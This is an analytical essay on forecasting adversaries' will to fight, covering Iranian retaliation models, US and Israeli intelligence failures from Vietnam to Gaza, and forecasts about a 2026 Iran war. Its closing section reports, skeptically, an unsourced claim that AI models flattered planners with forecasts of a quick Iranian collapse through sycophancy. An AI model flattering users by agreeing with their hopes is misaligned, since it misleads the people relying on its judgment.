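The highest value in each column is that model's forecast. The cost model predicts no response, because a strike cannot bring Soleimani back. The revenge model predicts the deadliest response whose consequences Iran could bear, and gives little weight to who knows about it. The honor model predicts that Iran will strike from its own territory, claim the attack, and limit casualties because they add risk without adding honor. If the chance of reprisal after a warned strike were 0.4, the honor model would also predict no response.

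On 8 January 2020 Iran fired more than a dozen missiles at Al-Asad air base in western Iraq and at a base near Erbil, and claimed the attack at once. Iraq's prime minister said Iran had told him about the attack shortly beforehand. Nobody died, though more than a hundred American troops suffered brain injuries. Iran's foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, announced that Iran had "concluded" its proportionate response and did not seek war.

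The honor model best predicts whether Iran would strike and how publicly. It is less clear how hard Iran meant to strike. General Mark Milley, then the highest-ranking American officer, said he believed the missiles were meant to kill. American commanders had moved many people and aircraft out of the way because of their own intelligence. If they had not, dozens might have died and the revenge model would look much better. A later alleged murder plot fits revenge better than honor because it was secret. In 2022 American prosecutors charged a member of Iran's Revolutionary Guards with plotting to murder John Bolton, a former national security adviser, probably in retaliation for Soleimani's killing.

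The second case followed the American bombing of three Iranian nuclear sites on 22 June 2025. The next day Iran fired missiles at Al Udeid, the large American base in Qatar. President Trump said that air defenses had stopped 13 of 14 missiles and that the other had posed no threat. He thanked Iran for giving "early notice". The attack damaged a communications dome but killed nobody, and within hours Trump announced a ceasefire between Iran and Israel.

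Iran's Supreme National Security Council said it had fired as many missiles as the United States had dropped bombs. Matching the number matters if the purpose is to get even, but it is not necessary for doing damage or deterring future attacks. A government that only wanted to avoid a wider war might also match the number, to signal to Washington that the exchange can stop there.

Fear of what the United States would do next explains Iran's restraint at Al Udeid better than a lack of will or weapons, since Iran fired hundreds of missiles at Israel during the same war and killed about thirty people. On this explanation, fear limited the size of the strike, while something else ruled out doing nothing. A model needs both factors to predict what happened.

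That other element could be domestic. Leaders who appear to back down may be punished at home for losing credibility, face or honor, a penalty political scientists call audience costs. A cost model can include this penalty, but it exists only because the public, or the Revolutionary Guards, care about credibility, face or honor.

Fitting a model to two known outcomes is also easy. Both cases ended in limited strikes, but a rule that Iran always limits its retaliation would have failed in 2026, when its retaliation was far larger.

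### Honor or reputation?

The forecast would be the same if the 30 points in the honor column represented the value of deterring the next American attack. Dafoe and colleagues consider it largely futile to debate whether leaders value reputation for itself or for its benefits. A threat deters best when carrying it out is automatic, and anger or a code of honor can make it so. A man who always avenges insults may do so without calculating and still benefit from the reputation.

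For a forecaster, though, the difference between strategic reputation and anger at an insult matters when resistance brings no future benefit but the anger remains. One way to tell the two motives apart is to check whether states resist more when they expect more challenges later. Dafoe and colleagues cite a study by Todd Sechser which found that states resist threats more often when the coercer is nearby, powerful or has a record of aggression, and so is likely to return. Barbara Walter found that governments have more incentive to resist one separatist group when many others might follow. Both findings favor strategic reputation, because an insult should provoke anger even when it comes from an opponent the state will never face again.

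With few exceptions, it made no significant difference whether others had seen the bump, even in the hallway game. Cohen and colleagues had expected southerners to react more strongly in front of witnesses. Only the publicly insulted southerners thought that an observer now saw them as less manly, but those insulted in private behaved much the same. This suggests a motive that does not depend on an audience, though the groups were too small to rule out a modest effect of being watched.

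Governments may care more about whether an attack is public. In September 2007 Israel bombed a nuclear reactor in Syria and said nothing in public, partly so that President Bashar al-Assad could ignore the attack. He denied that there had been a reactor and did not retaliate. A strong desire for revenge should have persisted despite Israel's silence, but the silence could have eased concern about either honor or reputation. Any wish to fight could also have faded once Syria considered the likely losses.

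Responses that no future opponent will see would be more revealing. A leader who orders a costly covert attack and makes sure nobody ever traces it gains no reputation from it. Neither does a commander who fights on after his government has fallen and there is no one left to impress. Such cases are hard to collect and interpret, since historians learn of secret operations only when the secrecy fails, and a commander may fight on because he expects to be killed anyway.

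An unforced apology is easier to observe. It addresses the insult but doesn't show that the injured side would have fought. A government defending its honor should therefore retaliate less after receiving one, while a government defending its reputation for resolve still has a reason to strike. The apology would have to be genuine. After an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people on board, President Reagan sent Tehran a note of "deep regret", which O'Neill does not count as an apology because it admitted no wrong.

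## Intelligence failures over the will to fight

In September 2014, three months after the Islamic State (ISIS) routed the Iraqi army in Mosul, the American director of national intelligence, James Clapper, said his agencies had reported the group's skill and the army's weaknesses but had not predicted the will to fight. Will to fight is the disposition of a soldier, army, government or people to keep fighting despite losses. According to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Intelligence chief outlines challenges*, Clapper said the agencies had made the same mistake in Vietnam, where they also underrated the enemy and overrated the ally.

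Critics of adversary models allege that analysts overlook devotion, which should lead them to expect people to give up too early. Overrating an ally is a different error, which leads analysts to expect resistance that never comes. Both errors appear in the best-known intelligence failures of the past sixty years, though most of these failures also have possible explanations more ordinary than devotion.

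### Vietnam

In 1965 the United States sent combat troops to South Vietnam, assuming that enough punishment would make the Communists stop. John Mueller's *The Search for the "Breaking Point" in Vietnam* (1980) collects the forecasts behind that decision. John McNaughton, an assistant secretary of defense, gave even odds of success by 1968, and his superior, Robert McNamara, gave even odds by early 1967. The CIA thought Hanoi would probably change its strategy, at least for a time, if it saw no early victory and came under damaging attack. None of these forecasters was very sure, so the failure counts against them less than if they had promised victory.

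American officials had reasons to hope Hanoi would give in. Guerrilla movements had died out in Greece, Malaya and the Philippines. The Communist side in Korea had settled for roughly the prewar border, and the Vietnamese Communists themselves had accepted a partition in 1954. Washington was also demanding less than it had of Japan, since Hanoi could keep its state if it left the south alone.

Planners also relied on force ratios, including a rule of thumb that a government needs about ten soldiers for every guerrilla. But *The War in Numbers* (2025) shows that South Vietnamese rosters listed more men than were serving, so the true ratio was worse than the one on paper. The count of enemy dead was unreliable too. When a former officer surveyed American generals who had held commands in the war, 61 percent said the body count was often inflated.

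Mueller cuts the official figure of about 950,000 Communist battle deaths to between 500,000 and 600,000. That is 2.5 to 3 percent of the 20 million people in the north and among its supporters in the south. Of the hundreds of participants in 100 international wars since 1816, almost none had lost as much as 2 percent of their population in battle. Japan lost 1.4 percent in the Second World War before it surrendered. Most of the states that lost more than 2 percent were fighting for survival in the world wars.

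Dividing by the population of both Vietnams lowers the share to between 1.7 and 2 percent, which is still above Japan's. The number of deaths may also be too low. In 1995 Vietnam's government said that 1.1 million of its fighters had died between 1954 and 1975, which is 5.5 percent of Mueller's population figure of 20 million.

Mueller concludes that American leaders made a reasonable mistake, because the historical record favored them and Hanoi turned out to be an extreme case. He also cites a study of 40 wars by Steven Rosen, in which the side with more strength but less tolerance for losses won about 60 percent of the time.

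Better evidence about this enemy was available, but researchers disagreed about what it meant. The RAND Corporation, a research organization working for the Pentagon, began interviewing Viet Cong prisoners and defectors in 1964. The first team, led by Joseph Zasloff and John Donnell, described a dedicated and cohesive movement. Leon Gouré, who took over the project, read later interviews as evidence that bombing was wearing the enemy down, and his reports were more welcome in Washington. Another RAND researcher, Konrad Kellen, eventually reached a conclusion close to the first team's. In Mueller's summary, Kellen found higher morale than among German soldiers in the Second World War or Chinese soldiers in Korea, and attributed it to belief in the cause, certainty of victory and hatred of the Americans rather than to fanaticism or Communist ideology.

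Devotion explains Vietnam better than it explains most of the other cases, though there is a serious rival explanation. In a reply printed with Mueller's article, Richard Betts argued that Hanoi had more at stake because it saw the south as part of its own country, while Washington had a limited interest in a distant one. On this account, V, the value of the stake, was very high for Hanoi, and American planners had set it too low. Betts also points out that Hanoi changed its timing after setbacks but never its aim. One would expect this of people defending a sacred value, but a patient government with a very high V would do the same. Hanoi also had reason to hope that the American public would tire of the war, although Mueller thinks it would have fought on without that hope.

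Some of the fault lay outside intelligence. Betts argues that, with few exceptions, American leaders committed themselves to the war knowing that Hanoi might hold out and hoping that it would not.

### Iran, 1978–79

Iran's revolution was a different problem because analysts had to judge whether a friendly ruler could survive mass protests. According to Open Briefing, the CIA judged in August 1978 that Iran was not even in a "prerevolutionary" situation, and a month later the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) expected the Shah to stay in power for another ten years. A CIA memorandum describes a draft national estimate, also from August 1978, titled *Iran: Continuity Through 1985*. The Shah left the country in January 1979.

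In the CIA's post-mortem, *Analysis of Performance on Iran's Domestic Crisis*, Devlin and Jervis (1979) traced the optimism to two beliefs. Analysts expected the Shah's opponents to fall out among themselves, and they expected him to order a crackdown if the unrest grew dangerous enough. Almost no evidence could have disproved either belief in time. A united opposition might still split later, and when the Shah didn't crack down, analysts took this as a sign that the situation was not yet serious.

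Robert Jervis, a political scientist, and John Devlin also looked at how analysts had treated religion. Craddock's *Through a Glass Darkly* quotes a State Department official who asked afterwards, "Whoever took religion seriously?" But the CIA's senior political analyst on Iran knew a good deal about Islam and had repeatedly asked for more information on the clergy. The agency still did not know how Ayatollah Khomeini's network worked. It had obtained and transcribed only one of his cassettes circulating in Iran, so it did not know what he was saying on most of them.

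Analysts also misunderstood what made Khomeini attractive. They thought he was mainly defending Islam against modernization, so they expected students and the secular middle class to keep their distance. Devlin and Jervis write that he also drew support by attacking the Shah for enriching the wealthy at the expense of the poor and for being an American puppet, a nationalist theme that the CIA's analysis never mentioned. They add that Shia clerics gain authority by attracting followers, which gave them an incentive to voice whatever grievances people had. The American embassy noticed this in August 1978, when it reported that "moderation apparently does not beget followers".

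That summer's events came close to testing whether concessions could win over the opposition. A new prime minister closed casinos and restored the Muslim calendar, concessions that would have seemed enormous a few months earlier. The religious leaders responded with more demands. They may have considered their cause sacred, but according to reports from the time, moderate clerics were afraid to agree to anything Khomeini opposed. Under either explanation, the failed concessions should have made CIA analysts less confident in the expected split, but they did not draw that conclusion.

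A nonmaterial motive was therefore important, but analysts' neglect of religion explains only part of the error. Poor intelligence collection and the Shah's own behavior explain much of it. The analysts were right about the army, which stayed loyal until the Shah seemed close to leaving, but they misjudged his willingness to use it. Even in retrospect, Devlin and Jervis found it hard to say why he held back.

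### The collapse in Mosul and Kabul

In June 2014 perhaps 1,500 ISIS fighters took Mosul from a garrison many times larger. The United States had spent years and billions of dollars building the Iraqi army, and American officials had expected it to hold the city. Asked whether his administration had overestimated that army, President Obama said this was "absolutely true", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Obama*.

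According to INSS's *The Rise of the Islamic State*, unnamed intelligence officials told reporters that they had warned about the jihadists since late 2013 and that the administration had paid too little attention, though officials accused of a failure have a reason to say this. In February 2014 the DIA's director publicly told Congress that the group would probably try to take territory in Iraq and Syria that year. The military analyst Frederick Kagan told PBS that desertions, and a large amnesty for deserters in 2013, had been visible signs of poor morale.

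The devotion of ISIS fighters, described earlier, helps explain why so few attacked so many, but corruption and bad leadership better explain why the defenders ran. Senior commanders fled Mosul before their men did. Later that year, Iraq's new prime minister found 50,000 "ghost soldiers", names on the payroll that belonged to no actual soldier. An analyst who used the official numbers had therefore overestimated the army's size before even considering its morale.

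Iraqi forces fought very differently when they retook Mosul in 2016 and 2017 than they had in 2014. The Pentagon put the losses of their elite counterterrorism service at 40 percent. The comparison is imperfect because these troops had always been better than the regular army, but they also had American air support and commanders who stayed. A forecaster who concluded in 2014 that Iraqis would not fight would have been wrong two years later.

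In Afghanistan, the agencies foresaw that the government could fall but overestimated how long it would last. In their public threat assessment of April 2021, they said that the government would struggle to hold off the Taliban if the coalition withdrew its support. By June, officials had told reporters that the government might fall within six months of the American departure, and around 10 August they said that Kabul could fall within 90 days. Kabul fell on 15 August, and President Ashraf Ghani fled.

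A general lack of will is a poor explanation for the collapse of the Afghan army in 2021, because some 66,000 Afghan soldiers and police had died in the war by then, compared with roughly 2,400 Americans. President Biden said that America had given Afghan forces every tool but could not give them the will to fight, and General Mark Milley said, in a remark that Atran quotes, that "we can't measure a human heart from a machine". The loss of American support fits the timing of the collapse much better than a lack of will does. American airstrikes fell from 7,423 in 2019 to 1,631 in 2020, and the contractors who kept Afghan aircraft flying left in 2021. The US inspector general for Afghan reconstruction concluded in 2022 that the decision to withdraw was the most important cause of the collapse. Corruption, unpaid wages and ghost soldiers had already weakened the army.

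An example shows how such an army can collapse in days. Suppose a soldier will hold his post if he thinks his side has at least a 0.3 chance of holding the province. While American aircraft are available, he puts the chance at 0.5. Their departure lowers it to 0.35, and he stays. Then a neighboring garrison makes a deal with the Taliban, the chance falls to 0.25, and he leaves, though his attachment to his country has not changed. His departure lowers the next garrison's estimate. Even an analyst who knows that the army is fragile would find it difficult to forecast the date of the collapse, because the date depends on who surrenders first.

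### Ukraine, 2022

Six months later, American agencies made the opposite mistake about Ukraine. *U.S. intelligence agencies review what they got wrong on Russia's invasion* (Merchant and Lee, 2022) reports that weeks before the invasion, someone in a private briefing asked intelligence officials whether Volodymyr Zelenskyy was more like Winston Churchill or Ashraf Ghani. Senator Angus King later said officials had explicitly told senators that Kyiv would fall in three days and Ukraine in two weeks, according to the North State Journal.

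In March 2022 the DIA's director, Lieutenant General Scott Berrier, told Congress he had questioned the Ukrainians' "will to fight" because they seemed less ready than he thought they should be. He called his own assessment a bad one. He had used military preparation as a measure of resolve, but Zelenskyy had played down the danger of invasion partly to prevent panic and protect the economy. The lack of visible preparation was therefore weak evidence of what Ukrainians would do once Russia attacked.

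In May, Berrier testified that the intelligence community as a whole had never assessed that Ukrainians lacked the will to fight. This is compatible with his March statement if he was then giving only his own view. According to Merchant and Lee, the agencies had reviewed private polls that suggested strong support for resistance, and people in Kharkiv, near the Russian border, were learning to shoot.

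The agencies also misjudged Russia. Senators complained that the agencies had overrated Russian morale, training, doctrine and noncommissioned officers, according to The Star's *US spy chiefs defend Russia-Ukraine intelligence* (2022). Sue Gordon, a former senior intelligence official, thought analysts had relied too much on counting Russian weapons.

In *A Conference on Today's Competitive Geopolitical Landscape* (2023), Avril Haines, then director of national intelligence, said US intelligence agencies had expected Russia to underestimate Ukrainian resistance. They had not worked out that Russia would therefore plan and equip itself for a short operation and be unprepared for a long one. On her account, the agencies had evidence of Ukrainian resolve but failed to factor its consequences into their forecast.

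Ukrainian resolve was clearly necessary for the outcome, since Kyiv would have fallen if nobody had defended it. But a competent Russian attack might have taken the city from equally determined defenders, and there is no way to say how much of the surprise each factor caused.

The same agencies had correctly predicted the invasion. Haines says skeptics abroad thought Vladimir Putin would not make such a damaging mistake, while American analysts tried to see the decision as he did, considering his wish to restore Russia's greatness and his fear of becoming the leader who lost Ukraine. The correct forecast is weaker evidence than it looks for taking status and history seriously, because the agencies could also see Russian troops massing on the border and Putin had material reasons to think delay would make an invasion harder.

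### Hamas before October 7, 2023

Israel misjudged whether an enemy would start a war, rather than whether it would keep fighting. Before October 2023, Israeli military intelligence judged that Hamas was deterred, wanted calm and preferred to improve Gaza's economy. In February 2025, the Israeli military published the results of its inquiries, which found that this belief had shaped how it interpreted evidence for years.

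Some evidence supported the belief. Hamas had stayed out of two rounds of fighting between Israel and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, in August 2022 and May 2023. It wanted permits for Gazans to work in Israel, and it accepted money from Qatar. On 7 October 2023, thousands of attackers and others crossed the border, killed about 1,200 people and took 251 hostages.

Misjudged capability explains much of the surprise. More than a year earlier, Israeli intelligence had obtained a Hamas plan for a mass assault, which it called Jericho Wall. Officers thought Hamas couldn't carry it out, and they expected the border barrier to stop anything larger than a limited raid. In July 2023 an analyst in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, warned that a Hamas exercise closely matched the plan, but a superior dismissed the scenario as imaginary. Someone who believed that Hamas wanted to launch such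 an attack but couldn't would have been just as surprised.

Hamas may also have encouraged the mistake. Shortly after the attack, the Hamas official Ali Baraka said the group had let Israel think it was busy governing Gaza. He may have been boasting after the event, but his claim matters for any model that learns from behavior, because an adversary can supply two years of misleading data.

Analysts who recognized Hamas's devotion to its goal would not have concluded that permits and money had changed its aims. Research on sacred values suggests that people can accept ordinary benefits without giving up a sacred goal. But analysts could not have predicted the date of the attack from that devotion alone. Hamas had held the same goal since 1987 and for many years mostly chose not to attack on a large scale, so a forecaster who expected an invasion every year because of its ideology would have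 given many false alarms.

### Which way the errors ran

The table groups the six cases by direction of error. "Client" here means an army or government that the forecasting country supported.

| Case | Opponent | Client | Rival explanations for the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam, 1965 | Underrated | Overrated | Unequal stakes; unreliable counts of troops and enemy dead |
| Iran, 1978 | Underrated | Overrated | Little contact with the opposition; the Shah's indecision |
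| Iraq, 2014 | Underrated | Overrated | Corruption; commanders who fled; neglected warnings |
| Afghanistan, 2021 | Underrated | Overrated | Loss of outside support; corruption; spreading surrenders |
| Gaza, 2023 | Underrated | None | Misjudged capability; possible deception |
| Ukraine, 2022 | Overrated | Underrated | Russia's poor planning and performance |

Clapper's pattern, an underrated enemy and an overrated ally, fits four of the six cases. In Gaza, Israel underrated its enemy but had no ally to overrate. The pattern may arise partly because officers who train a foreign army are judging their own work when they report on it, and that army often supplies the numbers. Opponents are also harder to observe, and contact with them may be politically awkward, as it was in Iran. But the United States had also trained Ukrainian troops for years, so the trainers' bias should have made analysts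 too optimistic about Ukraine.

A simpler rule that fits all six cases is that forecasters favored the side with more soldiers and better weapons. They favored South Vietnam with its American backers, the Shah, the Iraqi army, the Afghan army, Israel and Russia. The rule also fits what Milley and Gordon said about counting trucks and weapons.

In South Vietnam, Iraq and Afghanistan, forecasters expected too much resistance from one side and too little from the other. Raising the estimate of devotion equally for both sides would have improved one forecast and worsened the other. These errors therefore do not support the claim that forecasts predict surrender too often because they leave out devotion. An analyst has to know which side is more devoted, and evidence for this was often available from prisoner interviews in Vietnam, desertions in Iraq and opinion polls in Ukraine.

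### The forecasts nobody remembers

The table contains only failures, which makes it a poor guide to how forecasters usually err. Governments hold inquiries after unpleasant surprises, but not after a weak opponent gives in as analysts predicted.

A list of intelligence failures can be one-sided even when the forecasts are sound. Suppose analysts look at 100 contests between a strong side and a weak one, and give the weak side a 0.8 chance of yielding in each. It yields in 80 of them. The analysts are perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.16. Yet the 20 contests that surprised people all show the same error, which is underrating the weak side. If the analysts respond by lowering every forecast to 0.6, their score worsens to 0.20.

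In 1979, Devlin and Jervis wrote that studying only failures to detect danger implies that complacency is the usual error, when there may be many false alarms. They recommended examining successes and false alarms as well. They also doubted that the people who had been right about the Shah were better analysts, since those people had long thought him weak and had probably predicted his fall too early before.

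Some forecasts overrated an opponent's will. Before the 1991 Gulf War, several analysts expected thousands of American deaths, but tens of thousands of Iraqi soldiers surrendered and fewer than 150 Americans died in battle. Many governments had for years considered Bashar al-Assad the winner of Syria's civil war, but his army dissolved in less than two weeks in November and December 2024. Even a sacred homeland doesn't guarantee a long defense. In September 2023, the Armenian authorities of Nagorno-Karabakh agreed to disarm about a day after Azerbaijan attacked, and nearly the whole population then left. Popular memory is also biased, because last stands such as Thermopylae, Masada and the Alamo, all mentioned by Atran, became legends, while sensible surrenders rarely do.

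There seems to be no systematic public count of official forecasts about the will to fight. The closest figure, Rosen's 60 percent, measures who won rather than what anyone predicted. The best count of intelligence forecasts in general is a 2014 study by David Mandel and Alan Barnes, who scored 1,514 Canadian forecasts and found them accurate and, if anything, too cautious. Most of these forecasts concerned routine political and military developments, about which the analysts had more evidence than they would have about how an untested army will behave under attack. Still, the study shows that a list of famous intelligence failures can give a misleading picture of ordinary analysis.

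A proper count would cover every forecast an agency has made about whether an army or government would hold out, including the correct ones. It would record the probability, date and side for each forecast, and separate judgments of will from judgments of capability. Agencies have most of this material in classified files. Until someone scores these forecasts, the claim that analysts underrate opponents and overrate clients is a reasonable hypothesis drawn from a biased sample.

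### What American agencies did next

The two mistakes about Afghanistan and Ukraine, less than a year apart, put pressure on the agencies to change. Lillis and Bertrand reported in *US intelligence community launches review following Ukraine and Afghanistan intel failings* that in May 2022 the Senate Intelligence Committee sent the agencies a classified letter about both. The agencies had already begun a review. Haines told Congress that the review would treat "will to fight" and "capacity to fight" as separate questions, which at least addresses the confusion in Berrier's reasoning. The following year she said the agencies could improve their judgments of will, but that there was a limit to how much.

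The DIA built a method for assessing the will to fight from all its sources of intelligence. By November 2024 it had applied the method to several militaries, including China's, according to Breaking Defense's *After US underestimated Ukraine, DIA developed ‘will to fight’ analysis* (2024). The agency's director, Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse, said it wanted to include such assessments in its reports on military power. He gave no results, so outsiders cannot tell whether the method works.

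The Pentagon published a summary of its own evaluation of the will to fight in May 2025, and RAND published a guide to assessing it in small units in 2026. However, in *From the Editor* (2026), the introduction to a special issue of a military journal, Ben Connable writes that as of early 2026 the armed forces had no official joint definition of the will to fight and no widely available guide for military staffs. Connable, a retired Marine who led several government-funded studies of the subject, also thinks it very unlikely that anyone will ever build a reliable general model of it, because researchers have never agreed on a central model of human behavior.

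Connable still favors assessing the will to fight, because commanders already use intelligence about an enemy's plans, which is also uncertain. That is a fair argument for trying, but the agencies have not published the forecasts needed to judge whether the new methods are better than counting tanks.

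## The 2026 Iran war: who forecast what

American intelligence agencies misjudged Kabul in 2021 and Kyiv in 2022, but their main forecasts about Iran in 2026 were good. When the president and his advisers went to war, they expected a different outcome from the one the agencies had forecast.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, within a day. Iran fired on its Gulf neighbors and soon stopped most shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil. On 8 March senior clerics chose Khamenei's son Mojtaba to succeed him. A ceasefire began on 7 April, but peace talks in Pakistan collapsed, and a week into the truce President Trump blockaded Iran's ports. In June Washington and Tehran signed a memorandum to extend the truce and reopen the strait, but by the end of the month they were exchanging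 strikes again, according to Al-Monitor's *Another US-Iran truce, same Hormuz standoff* (2026). In August Trump ruled out extending the deal and Iran threatened a new offensive, according to The Irish Times' *Iran threatens new offensive while Trump rules out extending ceasefire deal* (2026). By 7 December talks had stalled and the blockade continued. ABC News reported five attacks on tankers in the region over three days. Iran wants Washington to meet seven conditions before the strait reopens, and its top security official called them non-negotiable on 4 December, according to CBS News' *Live Updates*.

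### What the intelligence agencies expected

About a week before the war, the National Intelligence Council, whose analysts write for all 18 American intelligence agencies, finished a classified report on what an attack would achieve. The council judged that even a large assault was unlikely to oust Iran's clerical and military establishment, according to *Intel report warns large-scale war 'unlikely' to oust Iran's regime* (2026), a Washington Post article republished by The Philadelphia Inquirer. The analysts expected the establishment to follow its procedures for keeping power if Khamenei died. They also saw no united opposition ready to take over, according to Price and Jalonick's *U.S. intel assessment* (2026). Nine months later, the regime is still in power, under a leader the clerics chose by the usual procedure.

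Suzanne Maloney, an Iran scholar at the Brookings Institution, credited the forecast to knowledge of Iran's institutions. The analysts needed to know who would pick the next leader and whether anyone else in the country had enough force to interfere, but they didn't need a theory of martyrdom.

The forecast is hard to score because the leaked accounts give no end date and "unlikely" covers a wide range of probabilities. The agencies' analytic standards define it as 20 to 45 percent, so if the regime outlasts the period the council had in mind, the Brier score would be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.20. The analysts also apparently left out some possibilities, such as a ground invasion or an American effort to arm Iran's Kurds.

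Other warnings concerned how Iran would retaliate. On 16 March Trump said of Iran's attacks on the Gulf states, "Nobody expected that. We were shocked." *Trump was warned of likely Iranian retaliation on Gulf allies, sources say* (Landay, Stewart and Banco, 2026) reported that prewar assessments had listed such attacks as a possible response, though not as "a guarantee". That is a fairly weak warning, because a long enough list of possible responses will include whatever the enemy does. The warning about the strait was firmer, since two sources said officials had told Trump before the war that Tehran would likely try to close it.

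*Missing Intelligence*, a commentary from the British defense think tank RUSI, reports that some weeks before the war the CIA also judged that hardliners from the Revolutionary Guards might replace Khamenei. The agency did not call any outcome certain. Mojtaba Khamenei is a cleric, but he has close ties to the Guards and is reportedly more hardline than his father was.

All of these accounts come from anonymous officials, who had a reason to publicize forecasts that came true. The agencies may also have made less accurate forecasts in February that nobody has leaked.

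### War games and expert opinion

American officials and officers had played war games about a conflict with Iran for years. Participants told The New York Times that in game after game, Iran responded to a major American attack by closing the Strait of Hormuz. The article, republished as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *War games and warnings on Strait of Hormuz went unheeded by Trump* (2026), also describes a mid-February drill by the Revolutionary Guards, officially named "Smart Control of the Strait of Hormuz".

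Pentagon planners wrongly expected Iran to fill the Strait of Hormuz with mines, which would have stopped its own tankers too. That made closure look self-defeating, and in June 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio called it "economic suicide" for Iran. Iran used few mines and instead threatened ships with missiles and cheap drones, which let it choose which tankers to target. Ships carrying Iranian oil kept sailing for weeks, until the American blockade.

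Rubio weighed Iran's costs and benefits but misjudged one of the costs. Suppose closing the strait is worth 60 to Iran as a bargaining tool. If closure costs Iran 100 in lost oil exports, Iran should leave the strait open. If Iran can keep exporting and closure costs it only 10, Iran should close it. An analyst could have corrected this forecast by learning more about drones, without considering sacred values.

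*How the Iran War Confirmed, Contradicted, and Complicated U.S. Policy* (Ewers and Tabatabai, 2026) compared what American specialists expected with what happened in the war's first weeks.

| Subject | What specialists expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The regime | It would survive the loss of its leaders | It survived, though much weaker |
| The next leaders | An attempt at regime change might empower the Guards and other radicals | Radicals gained influence |
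| The strait | Iran would close it only as a last resort | Iran closed it early, let chosen ships through and charged others tolls |
| Gulf states | Iran would hit American forces in some states and spare others, especially Oman | Iran attacked all six on the first day, including civilian sites |
| Iran's allies | Hezbollah, the Houthis and Iraqi militias would make the war costly for the attackers | Hezbollah and the militias did less than expected, and the Houthis first fired after a month |

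Specialists underrated Iran's readiness to attack its neighbors and overrated its allies' readiness, or ability, to fight for it. Hezbollah held back partly because Israel had already badly damaged it. That second judgment may need revising for the Houthis, who by late November were repeatedly attacking Saudi military and oil sites, according to ABC News. Still, an analyst who tried to correct the specialists' errors by assuming more devotion from Iran and all its allies would have made the forecast about the allies worse.

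### What the leaders expected

Trump hoped a four-to-six-week operation would force Iran to comply and perhaps bring down the Islamic Republic, according to Chatham House's *Trump asked questions of Iran when he did not know the answers* (2026). In February his envoy was puzzled that Iran had not "capitulated", which fits that hope. American commandos had captured President Nicolás Maduro of Venezuela with little loss in January, which encouraged Trump to expect something similar in Iran.

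Just Security's *How Good is Our Intelligence on Iran?* cites a report that Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, told Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu it could set off a quick and successful uprising in Iran by covert action, and that Netanyahu passed this promise on to Trump. American intelligence officials considered Israel's plans "detached from reality", and CIA director John Ratcliffe reportedly called the options for regime change "farcical", according to RUSI.

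No uprising came, but even Iranians who hated the government had good reason to stay at home. Security forces had killed thousands of protesters in January, and Trump had told Iranians to stay under shelter until the bombing ended. The lack of an uprising therefore doesn't show that Iranians rallied to the regime out of devotion. A guest commentary for RUSI lists the belief that people could protest under bombardment among the assumptions that failed.

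These expectations were the clearest underestimates of Iranian resistance among all the forecasts about the war. Trump and his advisers held them despite what their own agencies were telling them, so better analysis alone would probably not have changed the decision.

### Forecasts with numbers attached

In early May the CIA estimated that Iran could hold out against the blockade for at least three to four months before its economy suffered much more. The Washington Post reported the estimate in an article that The Philadelphia Inquirer republished as *U.S. intelligence says Iran can outlast Trump's Hormuz blockade for months*. An American official also said that Iran still had about 70 percent of its prewar missiles, whereas Trump had put the figure at 18 or 19 percent.

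Counting from early May, the CIA's period ended between early August and early September. Iran had still not accepted American terms in December, but this neither confirms nor refutes the estimate, because the CIA was forecasting hardship, not surrender. In the inequality p × C > V, the agency was estimating when C, the harm, would rise sharply. To predict how Iran would then respond, it would have had to judge V, the value of the stake, separately. Danny Citrinowicz, the Israeli researcher on Iran, did forecast Iran's choice, and so far he has been right. He told the Post that even several months of blockade would not make the regime yield, because its leaders "don't think they need to capitulate".

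Forecasts from prediction markets are easier to score. In early May, traders on Polymarket gave about a 15 percent chance that traffic through the strait would recover to half its prewar level by the end of the month. It did not, so the forecast's Brier score was about 0.02. The forecast was not difficult, because less than four weeks remained and no agreement was in sight.

*The Economist* asked the RAND Corporation to estimate the chance of a popular uprising in Iran using Integrated Strategic Forecasting, an AI system that RAND had finished building in February. The system gave a 20 percent chance that the regime would collapse or be replaced by the end of 2026 (*Cloudy, with a chance of revolt*, 2026). It had no classified intelligence for this forecast, and nobody vetted the inputs or the result, which RAND's staff would do for a government client.

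*The Economist* thought the 20 percent estimate was higher than many experts would venture, but it nearly matched the market price. On 4 May, Polymarket traders put the chance that the regime would fall before 2027 at 19 percent, according to Improve the News' *Will the Islamic Republic of Iran Experience Regime Collapse by 2027?* (2026). The agreement means little if RAND's system had market prices among its inputs.

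If the regime lasts until 31 December, RAND's forecast will score 0.04 and the market's about 0.036. If it falls in the last weeks of the year, both will score about 0.65. Either way, one event can't show whether the system is well calibrated. Corrado Scognamillo, who works on crisis risk at the United Nations Development Programme, told *The Economist* that conflict models become unreliable at predicting the start of a new conflict, partly because the data often miss what sets it off. For example, he said, a change in how people perceive inequality may do more to set off a conflict than growth in inequality itself. An Iranian uprising would be an event of this kind.

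### Did AI predict a quick collapse?

RAND's system rated collapse unlikely, but according to a popular story, AI predicted the opposite before the war. About three weeks into the fighting, a blog called House of Saud asserted that "AI simulations projected rapid regime collapse" and that AI logistics models had forecast that the strait would be secured within 12 hours. The passage spread through discussion sites under the title *Was the Iran War caused by AI psychosis?*

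The story reached a major newspaper on 4 April, when the Pakistani daily Dawn published the opinion column *Costly reliance* (2026). The column lists four predictions that AI models supposedly made: the regime would fall quickly, Iranians would fill the streets, the strait would stay open and the war would last a few days. The columnist credits these to "news reports" but names none. She blames sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users. Language models do have this tendency, but nobody has produced the forecasts it is meant to explain.

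The AI critic Gary Marcus was more careful. He labeled his piece, *In the Iran war, it looks like AI helped with operations*, a hot take and wrote that the United States had "presumably" used AI in its strategy. One of his readers replied that DeepSeek, a Chinese language model, had put the odds of successful regime change at basically zero just before the war. That anecdote is no better documented than the story it contradicts.

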